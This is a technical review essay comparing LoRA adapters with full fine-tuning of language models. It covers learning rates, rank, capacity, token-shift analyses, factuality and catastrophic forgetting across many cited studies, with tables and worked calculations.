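The ratio seems to be nearer 15 in runs of under about 100 steps. Changes to LoRA's matrix A hardly affect the model while matrix B is still close to its starting value of zero. The module therefore learns slowly at first and faster as B grows, so a short run benefits from a higher learning rate. Thinking Machines have no satisfactory explanation for the ratio of ten. Their theory predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, or 64 for a width of 4,096 and their α of 32. It also predicts that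 the ratio grows with width, but the observed ratio didn't.

LoRA's best learning rate hardly depends on its rank, changing by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. This is because the module's output is divided by its rank, r. A LoRA of rank r is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, each of which should change by the same amount, on average, in the first training step. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so a higher rank doesn't make the first change larger.

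Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 studies of LoRA and its variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves, on tasks that included instruction following, the best results of all ten were within one or two per cent of each other, which is consistent with He and colleagues' results. Many reported improvements over LoRA may therefore have come from differences in tuning.

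Poor tuning can also create a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small models to label prompts safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by two to three percentage points. When they searched for the best rate for each method on one of their two models, the lead disappeared. Labelling prompts is much simpler than answering them, so this result is weak evidence of how well LoRA teaches instruction following.

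### Which layers to modify, and batch size

Hu and colleagues originally recommended applying LoRA only to the attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. Thinking Machines found this clearly worse than applying it to the feed-forward layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only LoRA with 250 million parameters learned less than a feed-forward one with 240 million, so parameter count didn't explain the difference. Adding attention modules to the feed-forward ones didn't improve results further.

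Their tentative explanation is based on how training on one example changes the model's predictions on another. Early in fine-tuning, this effect depends mainly on how closely the gradients for the two examples align, and the layers with the most parameters contribute most to that alignment. In these models, those are the feed-forward layers. A LoRA that covers them can therefore approximate the early steps of full fine-tuning, but an attention-only LoRA can't.

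Large batches, where the training program averages over many examples before each update, also hurt LoRA more than full training. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's disadvantage grew with the batch size, and a higher rank didn't reduce it. This is probably because training two matrices through their product is different from training one matrix directly. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so using small batches largely avoids the problem.

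### How much a LoRA can hold

Low-rank LoRAs followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interpret this as the module running out of capacity. Past that point, a LoRA keeps learning rather than stopping at a fixed loss, but it learns less from each further example.

Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per parameter. Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token, so memorising a dataset takes at most about one bit per token. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so by this rough estimate it could memorise about 6 million tokens. A rank-256 LoRA on all layers has 700 million parameters and could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens.

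These are rough estimates. The figure of two bits comes from very long training on artificial facts, and nobody expects a module to memorise its training set in ordinary instruction tuning. Learning the general pattern of a good answer should take less capacity than memorising every answer, but Thinking Machines do not say how much less. The calculation still explains why LoRA falls behind on datasets as large as those used in pretraining.

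Higher ranks also require more computation. For a square matrix of width N, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token, counting the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient for the weights. LoRA skips the gradient for the original weights but has to train its own matrices of rank r, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. At a width of 4,096, that is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning at rank 8, and 79% at rank 256.

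### Reinforcement learning needs less room

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 LoRA trained this way matched full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. On a larger and harder set, LoRAs of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace.

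They had expected this because such training supplies very little information. Each update multiplies the direction that would make the sampled answer more probable by a single number, the advantage, which measures how far the answer's score was above or below the average for that problem. The direction doesn't depend on the score, so only the advantage carries information about which answers are correct. If answers are marked right or wrong, each one provides about one bit. One of their experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits in total, while a rank-1 LoRA has around 3 million parameters.

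This argument applies to reinforcement learning but not to learning from written examples. A thousand-token demonstration can teach the model something at every token, and Thinking Machines estimated that this provides about a thousand times as much information per token as reinforcement learning does. A rank that is large enough for reinforcement learning may therefore be too small for instruction tuning.

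### Ninety-eight per cent of the gain

*LoRA Without Regret* judged its instruction-tuning runs by loss on public datasets. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four datasets from commercial customers, using nine Qwen3 and Llama models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and 5,000 examples per run. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over the original model.

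The LoRAs in this study had rank 64, covered every linear layer and contained between 3.1% and 12.6% as many parameters as the model. The share is larger in small models because, for a square matrix, it equals twice the rank divided by the width. Rank 64 therefore amounts to 12.5% at a width of 1,024 but 3.1% at 4,096. Even the smallest of these shares is about 25 times that of the LoRA in the ReFT comparison and nearly 800 times that of LoReFT, so the 98% figure can't be used as evidence for modules that small.

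Smaller ranks came close, however. On two of the datasets, halving the rank from 64 to 32 raised the loss by less than 0.003 nats, and reducing it to 8 raised the loss by 0.006 to 0.010. Doubling the rank to 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 at best. With only 5,000 examples, extra capacity seems to help little, as expected from the capacity argument.

O'Neill and colleagues also scored the trained models with AI judges they had built with the customers. In a separate experiment that varied the number of passes through the data, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the trained task. But the customers' tasks were narrow, and the 8B model could already follow instructions before training, scoring 78% on IFEval. The study therefore mostly shows that LoRA can add a specialised skill to such a model.

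Their best learning rates don't fit Thinking Machines' rule. LoRA did best at 0.001 and full fine-tuning at about 0.00003, a ratio of 33. They tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, so the measured ratio could hardly have fallen between 10 and 33, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Their runs were also short, which favours a higher rate for LoRA.

A developer can't safely copy either rule. In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained LoRAs on Llama 3.1 8B with a constant learning rate. The best rate was 0.0001, and at 0.001 training collapsed, with the loss rising from about 0.62 to more than 4. O'Neill and colleagues lowered the rate gradually during each run, and their results also got worse when they kept it constant at 0.001. The best starting rate therefore depends on how the rate changes during training as well as on the kind of module.

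### A task on which LoRA failed

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They trained Qwen models that had already been instruction-tuned to follow a flowchart in conversation, for example to collect a traveller's preferences, check that nothing is missing, suggest destinations and confirm a booking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training conversations by following paths through the chart. The Qwen models never saw the chart, so they had to infer the procedure from the conversations.

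The team then had each trained model talk to a simulated customer in 200 scenarios. AI judges rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for task success, which meant following the procedure correctly to a suitable end.

| Procedure and model | Judge | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 3B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Travel booking, 3B | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
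| Zoom support, 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Zoom support, 8B | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance claims, 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| Insurance claims, 8B | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

Full fine-tuning beat LoRA in every comparison, with the largest gap on insurance claims, the most complicated procedure. In the travel experiment, more than 95% of the LoRA models' conversations reached some conclusion, but the models often skipped steps or finished too early. The size of the gap depended heavily on the judge. For travel booking at rank 32, it was 1.57 points with Claude as judge and 0.68 with GPT-4.1, which gave less weight to contradictions and invented details as long as the model went through the stages.

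The limited hyperparameter tuning leaves the cause uncertain. Dennis and colleagues tried one learning rate for LoRA, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. This matches Thinking Machines' rule, but O'Neill and colleagues' result shows that the best ratio varies between set-ups. Dennis and colleagues also set α to twice the rank r. This is a common choice, but it cancels the division by r that keeps the best learning rate steady across ranks, so the first update at rank 128 was about eight times as large as at rank 16. Task success on travel booking fell as the rank rose from 32 to 128. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on surface patterns, but the larger steps could equally be responsible, since step size rose with rank.

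It is also unclear which version of the LoRA model the team tested. For full fine-tuning, they kept the version with the lowest held-out loss, reached after four passes through the travel data. They don't describe making a similar selection for LoRA. They say only that it trained for 20 passes, and its loss was lowest after three and then rose. If they tested the LoRA model after all 20 passes, they compared an overtrained model with a fully fine-tuned one saved at its lowest loss.

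Dennis and colleagues argue that no amount of tuning could have closed the gap. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and calculated how well a matrix of limited rank could approximate the difference. For travel booking, the best rank-128 approximation captured only 42.5% of the difference, measured by the sum of squared entries. A LoRA of that rank therefore can't reproduce the change that full fine-tuning made.

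But a LoRA doesn't need to reproduce that change to produce the same behaviour. If every input a matrix receives in practice points in the same direction, a rank-1 update can have exactly the same effect on those inputs as a full-rank update. Nothing in full fine-tuning keeps its changes low-rank, so it may spread them over many directions that the task doesn't need. Earlier research reviewed by Alderete and colleagues supports this. On programming and mathematics, the changes made by full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA, yet a LoRA of rank 256 still matched full fine-tuning at instruction tuning. The high rank of the update is therefore consistent with a real limit on LoRA but doesn't prove that one exists.

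### Why a lower loss can go with worse behaviour

In the travel experiment, LoRA had a lower held-out loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89 nats per token). Dennis and colleagues take this as proof that LoRA hadn't learned too little. But 0.81 is LoRA's loss after three passes over the training data, and its low task-success score may come from a later version of the model.

Even for a single version of a model, loss can be a poor guide to behaviour, because it weights every token equally, while following a procedure correctly may depend on only a few. In a 200-token reply, for example, one token might decide whether the model asks for a missing date or goes straight to payment. If the probability of the right choice falls from 90% to 50%, the loss on that token rises by 0.59 nats, but the average over the reply rises by only 0.003. Slightly better predictions on the other 199 tokens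 would hide that rise. Over three such decisions, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 73% to 12.5%.

Held-out loss also tests the model under easier conditions than a real conversation. It measures how well the model predicts each token when given the correct text before it. In a conversation, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies. If it failed to ask for the date, every later step starts from a situation that the training examples may not contain.

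Loss and score also disagree for the hidden-state edits, but in the other direction. In the comparison on Tülu 3, LoRA at rank 4 had a lower loss than DiReFT at rank 64, 0.641 against 0.663, but its average score was more than three points lower. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss ranked models well when the base model, dataset and training method were all the same. It was much less reliable between model families, where Llama sometimes had a lower loss than a Qwen model of similar size but a worse score from the judges. In their experiments, loss was also an unreliable guide to when to stop training. It was lowest after about two passes through the data and then rose, while the judged quality on the trained task held steady or improved through eight.

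## How do the answers of the two kinds of model differ?

Two models with similar scores can still write different answers. LoRA-trained models tend to choose words the base model would also have chosen, while fully fine-tuned models take more of their wording from the training data, including some wrong facts. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They concluded that LoRA teaches a model only how to start its sentences and what style to use, and that full fine-tuning damages its knowledge. But they trained both kinds of model at the same learning rate, so their experiment supports only a weaker conclusion.

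### Token-shift analysis

Ghosh and colleagues used a method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which compared Llama-2-chat with its base model. The tuned model answers an instruction, always choosing the most probable next token. For each position in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the same instruction and the answer up to that point, and record the probability it assigns to every possible next token.

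They compare the two models at each position in three ways. The base rank is the place of the tuned model's token in the base model's list. A token in first place is unshifted, one in second or third place is marginal, and anything lower is shifted. The base probability is the probability that the base model gave to that token. The KL divergence compares the complete distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

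The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the base model gives two tokens 50% each and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence of the tuned model from the base is 0.37 nats.

When asked for the smallest breed of dog, one fully fine-tuned model in the study answered the Cheshire Cat. After the words "Smallest dog breed is the", a base model would probably rank "Cheshire" very low, so that token would count as shifted. Once "Cheshire" is in the text, "Cat" is the obvious continuation and would count as unshifted. An answer can therefore be wrong even when almost all its tokens are unshifted, because one shifted token can determine the tokens that follow.

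### Where the shifts occur

The team trained Llama-2 models of three sizes, Mistral 7B and the small Phi-1.5 on instruction datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples. Full fine-tuning shifted the token distributions much more than LoRA, which shifted them only slightly regardless of dataset size. Both shifts were smaller in larger models.

With LoRA, the divergence was highest in the first 5% of each sentence (one token in a 20-token sentence) and then fell sharply. With full fine-tuning, it was spread more evenly. LoRA mostly shifted openers such as "However" and style words such as "typically", while full fine-tuning shifted words of all kinds.

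A weak push from any training method could produce the LoRA pattern, because a base model is usually less certain how to start a sentence than how to finish a name. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 55% and "However" 45% at the start of a sentence. Adding 1 to the score of "However" raises it to 69% and makes it the more likely word. If the expected token in the middle of a name has a probability of 99%, the same push raises the alternative from 1% to only 2.7%. So the concentration of changes at sentence openings doesn't show that LoRA can learn only openings.

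### The factuality scores

GPT-4 Turbo rated the models' answers to 800 general instructions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality. These are the factuality scores for Llama-2 models trained on Tulu-V2-Mix, a blend of public instruction datasets:

| Model | LoRA, 1,000 examples | Full, 1,000 examples | LoRA, 326,000 examples | Full, 326,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
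| 7B | 3.48 | 2.13 | 3.72 | 3.35 |
| 13B | 3.76 | 2.57 | 4.05 | 3.33 |
| 70B | 4.25 | 3.12 | 4.43 | 3.75 |

At every model size, LoRA with 1,000 examples scored higher than full fine-tuning with 326 times as many. For the 7B model the lead was only 0.13, and it depended on the choice of examples. Full fine-tuning on the large dataset scored 3.35, while LoRA scored 3.30 with 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of AI-written responses, and 2.94 with LIMA, a set of 1,000 curated examples.

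With LoRA, the larger dataset raised the 7B model's factuality by 0.24, almost twice the lead in the headline comparison, and raised its other four scores too. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless say that more data doesn't significantly improve LoRA. Full fine-tuning gained much more from the extra data, 1.22 points at 7B, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that full fine-tuning mainly destroys knowledge.

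The 7B results also contradict the paper's claim that a model trained with LoRA on 1,000 general examples answers medical questions better than one fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. The fully fine-tuned 7B model scored higher on all five qualities, though by only 4.37 to 4.35 on factuality. The 70B results do favour LoRA, by 4.56 to 4.21. But all ten scores for the 70B models trained on the 52,000 medical examples are identical to those for the 13B models, so one set is probably a copying error.

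Data quality affected full fine-tuning far more than LoRA. When trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, the fully fine-tuned 7B model scored 2.07 for factuality and the LoRA model scored 3.42. When trained on only the 9,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated as good, the fully fine-tuned model's score rose to 3.10 and the LoRA model's fell to 3.34. Most of LoRA's advantage on the full set therefore came from the poor examples, because a method that learns less from its examples also picks up fewer of their faults.

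### Facts borrowed from the training set

To find out where the errors came from, four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the fully fine-tuned models' answers. About 72% of these phrases appeared somewhere in the instruction dataset, and about 89% of their tokens were shifted or marginal. The experts then looked for a training example on a similar concept that could have supplied each phrase. They found one for 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned Llama-2 7B models, but for only 13.9% of 500 such phrases from LoRA models.

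The Cheshire Cat came from a training example that listed famous cartoon cats. When asked how people got rid of hornets before insecticides, the same model recommended a mosquito zapper, which appeared in a training example as a remedy for mosquitoes indoors. The LoRA model answered that people used smoke.

Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, but they didn't test this directly by retraining the model without the suspected example and checking whether the error disappeared. Instead, they reworded the questions, which sometimes produced a correct answer, but the model still named the Cheshire Cat when they asked for the smallest breed "in the canine world". Some matches must also be accidental, since a large dataset contains many common phrases. The low figure for LoRA suggests that accidental matches are fairly rare, so the borrowing looks real. Both percentages are shares of the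 marked phrases and don't measure how many errors each kind of model made.

Copying the style of the training data can also cause errors. LIMA's training responses average about 2,500 tokens, and the fully fine-tuned 7B model trained on them wrote answers averaging about 1,160. When it lacked the knowledge to continue, it often made up details. After GPT-4 shortened the training responses to about 520 tokens, the model's answers shrank to about 540. With LoRA, the same shortening raised factuality from 2.94 to 3.16. A module that learns only to write at length may therefore also make a model produce more false statements.

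### The shared learning rate

Every model in the study trained for three passes at a learning rate of 0.00005, and the LoRAs had rank 8. LoRA usually needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and earlier research reviewed by Alderete and colleagues found it more sensitive to a poorly chosen rate. The LoRA models may have stayed close to the base model simply because the learning rate was low for LoRA. The runs on 1,000 examples were also very short, with about 94 updates in batches of 32, and LoRA works better with an even higher rate in short runs.

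Lack of capacity is a less likely explanation. Ghosh and colleagues tried ranks from 2 to 32 and saw little difference. Alpaca's responses total about 14 million tokens, and by Thinking Machines' rough estimate of two bits per parameter, a rank-8 LoRA on every layer of the 7B model could memorise nearly three times that.

Some results suggest that full fine-tuning was too aggressive. Mistral 7B, fully fine-tuned on all of Alpaca, scored 1.04 for helpfulness and 1.20 for factuality, close to the lowest possible marks, while its LoRA counterpart scored 4.30 and 4.29. Scores this low look like failed training rather than a gradual loss of facts. Llama-2-chat 7B, whose full weights Meta trained, scored 4.34 for factuality, compared with 3.72 for the LoRA model trained on 326,000 examples. Ghosh and colleagues attribute its higher score to reinforcement learning from human preferences or to a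 better and larger dataset. They also note that token shifts in models of this kind resemble those of LoRA more than those of their own fully fine-tuned models, so full training can leave most token choices unchanged.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the learning rate. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache. The experiments swap these caches between a base model and its tuned version. When the tuned model writes from the base model's cache, more of the trained behaviour survives if training used a higher learning rate. For one behaviour, German in Qwen2.5, full fine-tuning gave results similar to LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. If that ratio held for Llama-2, Ghosh and colleagues would have needed a LoRA learning rate of about 0.0004 for a fair comparison. LoRA's rank affected how much of the behaviour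 survived only at higher learning rates, which may be why Ghosh and colleagues saw so little effect from changing the rank.

Slow training doesn't fully explain the small shift, though. With 326,000 examples, the LoRA models received about 30,000 updates, yet their token distributions shifted no more than after 94 updates. If the low learning rate had only slowed LoRA down, the shift should have grown. The low rate may have led LoRA to a different solution, or LoRA may inherently tend to stay closer to the base model.

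The study supports two fairly modest conclusions. A lightly trained LoRA can draw good answers out of a base model with few examples, and full fine-tuning on small public datasets can make a model repeat details from them in the wrong place. The study doesn't establish that full fine-tuning must degrade knowledge, or that LoRA can't acquire it. Ghosh and colleagues limit their findings to general-purpose instruction data and accept that training for a particular field might add knowledge. Repeating full fine-tuning at a tenth of the learning rate, and LoRA at ten times the learning rate, would have tested the explanation with little extra compute.

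### Later token-shift studies

*The Imitation Game* (2026) later used token-shift analysis to compare supervised training with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on reasoning examples left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, while reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO left 95.1% unshifted and shifted only 0.2%. The type of training signal can therefore make a large difference to the shift, apart from whether the base is frozen.

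*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, but measures how far each model's distribution lies from the average of the two. Unlike KL divergence, this measure is the same whichever model comes first, and it stays bounded even when one model gives a token almost no probability.

Even when training shifts few tokens, those tokens can be subject-matter terms. *ADEPT* (2025) tested a method that expands a model and continues its pretraining on text from one field. After medical training, the method had shifted 2.18% of tokens, compared with 5.61% for full training, and the shifted tokens were mainly medical terms. After mathematical training, the figures were 1.24% and 4.37%, and the shifted tokens included "theorem" and "equation". The method is not LoRA, and its training text was not a set of instructions, but the results show that a low percentage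 of shifted tokens does not prove that a model has learned only style.

None of these comparisons sets LoRA against full fine-tuning with the learning rate tuned for each, which is what the original claim needs.

### Do modules learn only style?

The claim is part of a broader idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that instruction tuning mostly selects the format in which the model expresses it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the change from instruction tuning is superficial in this sense, but argues that reasoning ability may not be.

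Results from a simple module support the idea in part. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a "shift adapter", which, unlike LoRA, adds the same shift for every input. On three models without any instruction tuning, it raised the average score over 17 tasks from 0.592 to 0.748, compared with 0.743 for LoRA at rank 8 and 0.707 for full fine-tuning. A fixed shift can store little information specific to each question, so most of the improvement probably came from abilities the base models already had. In a wider test on 18 models, LoRA also shifted the models in a similar direction to the shift adapter, with an average alignment of 0.53 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.07 for a random LoRA.

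LoRA mostly draws out existing ability on these tasks, but it can also absorb some of the content of its training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained three small models on synthetic documents about cake baking, a drug approval and abortion in Kansas. The researchers could detect the subject from the change in the models' hidden states after either LoRA or full fine-tuning, with slightly stronger traces after full fine-tuning. A module that had learned only sentence openings and tone would be unlikely to leave such traces. The result doesn't show that the model can use the content to answer questions correctly.

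### Similarity bias

LoRA might still favour familiar material even when both methods are well tuned. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) finds that full fine-tuning favours simple features of the training data whatever the task, a simplicity bias, while LoRA favours features that were already common in pretraining, which the paper calls a similarity bias.

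The two kinds of model could give different answers when more than one cue predicts the label. Suppose every positive film review in a training set contains both warm praise and an unusual symbol, and either cue predicts the label perfectly. A model with a strong simplicity bias might rely on the symbol, while a LoRA model with a similarity bias might rely on the praise, since praise is common in ordinary text. Both would score 100% on similar reviews, but they would disagree about a hostile review that contained the symbol, which the LoRA model would label correctly. If the task were to detect the symbol, the LoRA model's preference for praise would be a disadvantage.

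A similarity bias would fit the finding that LoRA's answers stay close to the base model's. Those answers could still be false, because the base model can learn misconceptions that are common in pretraining text. Gentle training could also keep the answers close, so telling the two explanations apart requires comparing models that have learned the new task equally well, each trained at its own best learning rate.

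## Does a model with a frozen base forget less?

LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when a developer chooses each method's settings only for performance on the new task. Much of the difference seems to come from how much training changes the model. A developer can also limit that change in full fine-tuning by lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier. One recent comparison of many runs found fully fine-tuned models that had learned more and forgotten less than the LoRA models. Almost all of this evidence concerns LoRA, so it doesn't settle whether modules that edit hidden states reduce forgetting.

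### The claim that there is "nothing to forget"

Kishore's claim that a frozen base has "nothing to forget" rests on three small tests. With the module that corrects its final predictions, the model answered as many questions correctly as the base model did alone: 125 of 200 on MMLU, 144 of 200 on BoolQ and 6 of 8 on a third test. These totals could match even if the module made some correct answers wrong, as long as it fixed an equal number of wrong ones.

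Freezing can't explain the result, since Kishore's LoRA, also on a frozen base, did worse on all three tests and got nothing right on the smallest. Two other features of the successful module are better candidates. It acts only after the last layer, so it can't disturb the computation before that point. Kishore also trained it with a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions:

total loss = task loss + λ × KL(base ‖ corrected)

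with λ set to 0.1. Such a penalty would be unnecessary if freezing alone preserved behaviour. The paper doesn't list it among the LoRA's settings, and the LoRA also trained for more steps, so the comparison may exaggerate the module's advantage. In another run, with a penalty ten times weaker, the module still scored 62.5% on MMLU. This suggests that its position matters more than the penalty, but that run also had a different rank and more training.

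Some of the LoRA's lower scores may partly reflect the format of its answers rather than lost knowledge. It scored 32% on MMLU and 55% on BoolQ, where guessing would give about 25% and 50%. On a fourth test, the base model scored zero out of 200 because it wrote sentences and the scoring program accepted only a single letter. A LoRA trained to give a different kind of answer could fail in the same way even if it had retained the knowledge. The exam used to measure learning is also flawed, because all 60 of its questions appear word for word in the training data.

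### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known comparison is by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, they used instruction data (73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of worked mathematics problems) and plain text (up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages). They compared full fine-tuning with LoRAs of rank 16, 64 and 256 that modified every attention and feed-forward matrix.

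They measured learning on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and on GSM8K. They measured retention by the average score on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday event), ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and WinoGrande (identifying what a pronoun refers to). Random guessing would average about 33% on these three tests.

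Forgetting was worst after training on programming instructions. After 16 passes through the data, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on the three tests. The LoRAs averaged 60.9% at rank 16, 51.0% at rank 64 and 51.7% at rank 256, compared with about 65% for all three LoRAs after a single pass. But the rank-16 LoRA also learned less. After four passes it solved 35.8% of the programming problems, while full fine-tuning solved 47.0% and the rank-256 LoRA 49.8%.

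A fairer comparison is between models that have learned about the same amount, which the results allow for each kind of data:

| Training data | Method and duration | New skill | Average on the three general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming instructions | LoRA, rank 256, 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Programming instructions | Full, 8 passes | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics instructions | LoRA, rank 256, 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% |
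| Mathematics instructions | Full, 2 passes | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Python code | LoRA, rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Python code | Full, 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | LoRA, rank 256, 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% |
| Mathematical web pages | Full, 4 billion tokens | 22.4% | 62.9% |

On programming instructions, LoRA retained 18.5 points more than full fine-tuning at the same level of skill. On mathematics instructions, both methods retained the same amount, and full fine-tuning learned slightly more. On mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning beat LoRA's best result on both learning and retention with a quarter of the data. Biderman and colleagues similarly conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics. The paper's title describes a different comparison, in which both methods train for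 the same time.

They also trained on Tülu-v2-mix, the broad instruction dataset that Ghosh and colleagues used. This experiment was their closest to ordinary instruction tuning, and it produced little forgetting. After two passes, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 66.0% on the three general tests, compared with 64.9% to 65.3% for the LoRAs. It also scored highest then on conversation, mathematics and general knowledge. After six passes, its average had fallen to 62.1%, while the LoRAs averaged 62.9% to 65.7%. Full fine-tuning therefore forgot more only when it continued well past its best point. Gaps of about one point between single runs may be chance, but developers have little reason from these results to expect heavy forgetting in a short run on mixed instruction data.

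### Diversity of outputs

Full fine-tuning also made the model's answers less varied. Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem from models trained on programming instructions, and counted how many were different. The fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct solutions than the base model, both correct and incorrect, and the LoRA model fell in between. This measure is crude, because two programs count as different even if they differ only in spacing.

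More varied attempts brought no clear benefit in this experiment, though they could help a user who can run many programs and keep one that works. The team drew 256 solutions per problem and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would pass. Full fine-tuning did better than the rank-256 LoRA for small k. The gap narrowed as k grew, but LoRA didn't overtake full fine-tuning.

The team also tried restraining full fine-tuning with two standard techniques, weight decay and attention dropout, which randomly ignores some of the attention during training. Neither reduced forgetting, while a rank-256 LoRA learned as much and forgot less. But both techniques are meant to stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely. There was little reason to expect weight decay to preserve what the base model knew, because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained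 values.

### A low forgetting score from a model that learned little

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a much larger difference. Pandey trained BERT, an older model that classifies text instead of writing it, on four tasks in turn: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. Pandey measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on an earlier task after training on later ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether BERT retained what it learned in pretraining.

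Over five runs, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with a rank-8 LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model was still more accurate at the end, averaging 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had initially learned far more from the training.

The published averages show roughly how much more. Adding the forgotten points back to the three earlier tasks gives the average accuracy just after the model learned each task:

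full fine-tuning: (4 × 64.5 + 3 × 19.9) / 4 ≈ 79%

LoRA: (4 × 59.5 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 ≈ 60%

All four tasks have two possible answers, and on two of them one answer is correct more than two-thirds of the time. A model that always gave the more common answer would average about 60%. The LoRA model may have learned so little that it had almost nothing to forget.

Another result fits this explanation. When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, LoRA's accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell by about 36 points. A model would lose about that much if it switched from always answering yes to always answering no.

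The low forgetting Pandey found with LoRA is probably due to the learning rate. Like Ghosh and colleagues, Pandey used the same rate for both methods. Pandey's rate, 0.00002, is probably too low for LoRA. Pandey instead attributes the low forgetting to freezing, partly because forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen. Training only the final classifier gave 3.1% forgetting, close to the 2.6% for LoRA in the same set of runs. But a model with so few trainable parameters may also learn less, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

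### One tuned run or a whole frontier

A graph can show the trade-off between learning and forgetting, with retained earlier ability on the horizontal axis and skill at the new task on the vertical axis. Each trained model is a dot, and the best position is the top right. A lower learning rate usually moves the dot down and to the right, since the model learns less and retains more. A method's frontier is the curve that joins the dots no other run of that method beats on both measures.

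These invented scores show how one run per method and a whole frontier can lead to opposite conclusions:

| Learning rate, relative to each method's usual range | Full fine-tuning: new skill, retained ability | LoRA: new skill, retained ability |
|---|---|---|
| High | 64, 54 | 62, 58 |
| Medium | 63, 60 | 60, 59 |
| Low | 58, 62 | 54, 61 |

A researcher who tunes each method only for the new skill will choose the high learning rate for both. At that rate, full fine-tuning scores 64 on the new skill and 54 on retained capabilities, while LoRA scores 62 and 58, so LoRA has learned less and forgotten less. But full fine-tuning at the medium rate scores 63 and 60, which beats LoRA's high-rate and medium-rate runs on both measures, and its low-rate run beats LoRA's low-rate run too. On the graph, LoRA's whole curve lies below and to the left of the curve for full fine-tuning, even though LoRA's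 top dot is further right than full fine-tuning's top dot.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found this pattern in real models. They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass through MetaMathQA, the mathematics instructions that Biderman and colleagues had used. They tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning and four for LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tested each run at several points during training. The best trade-offs between learning mathematics and retaining earlier capabilities were better with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

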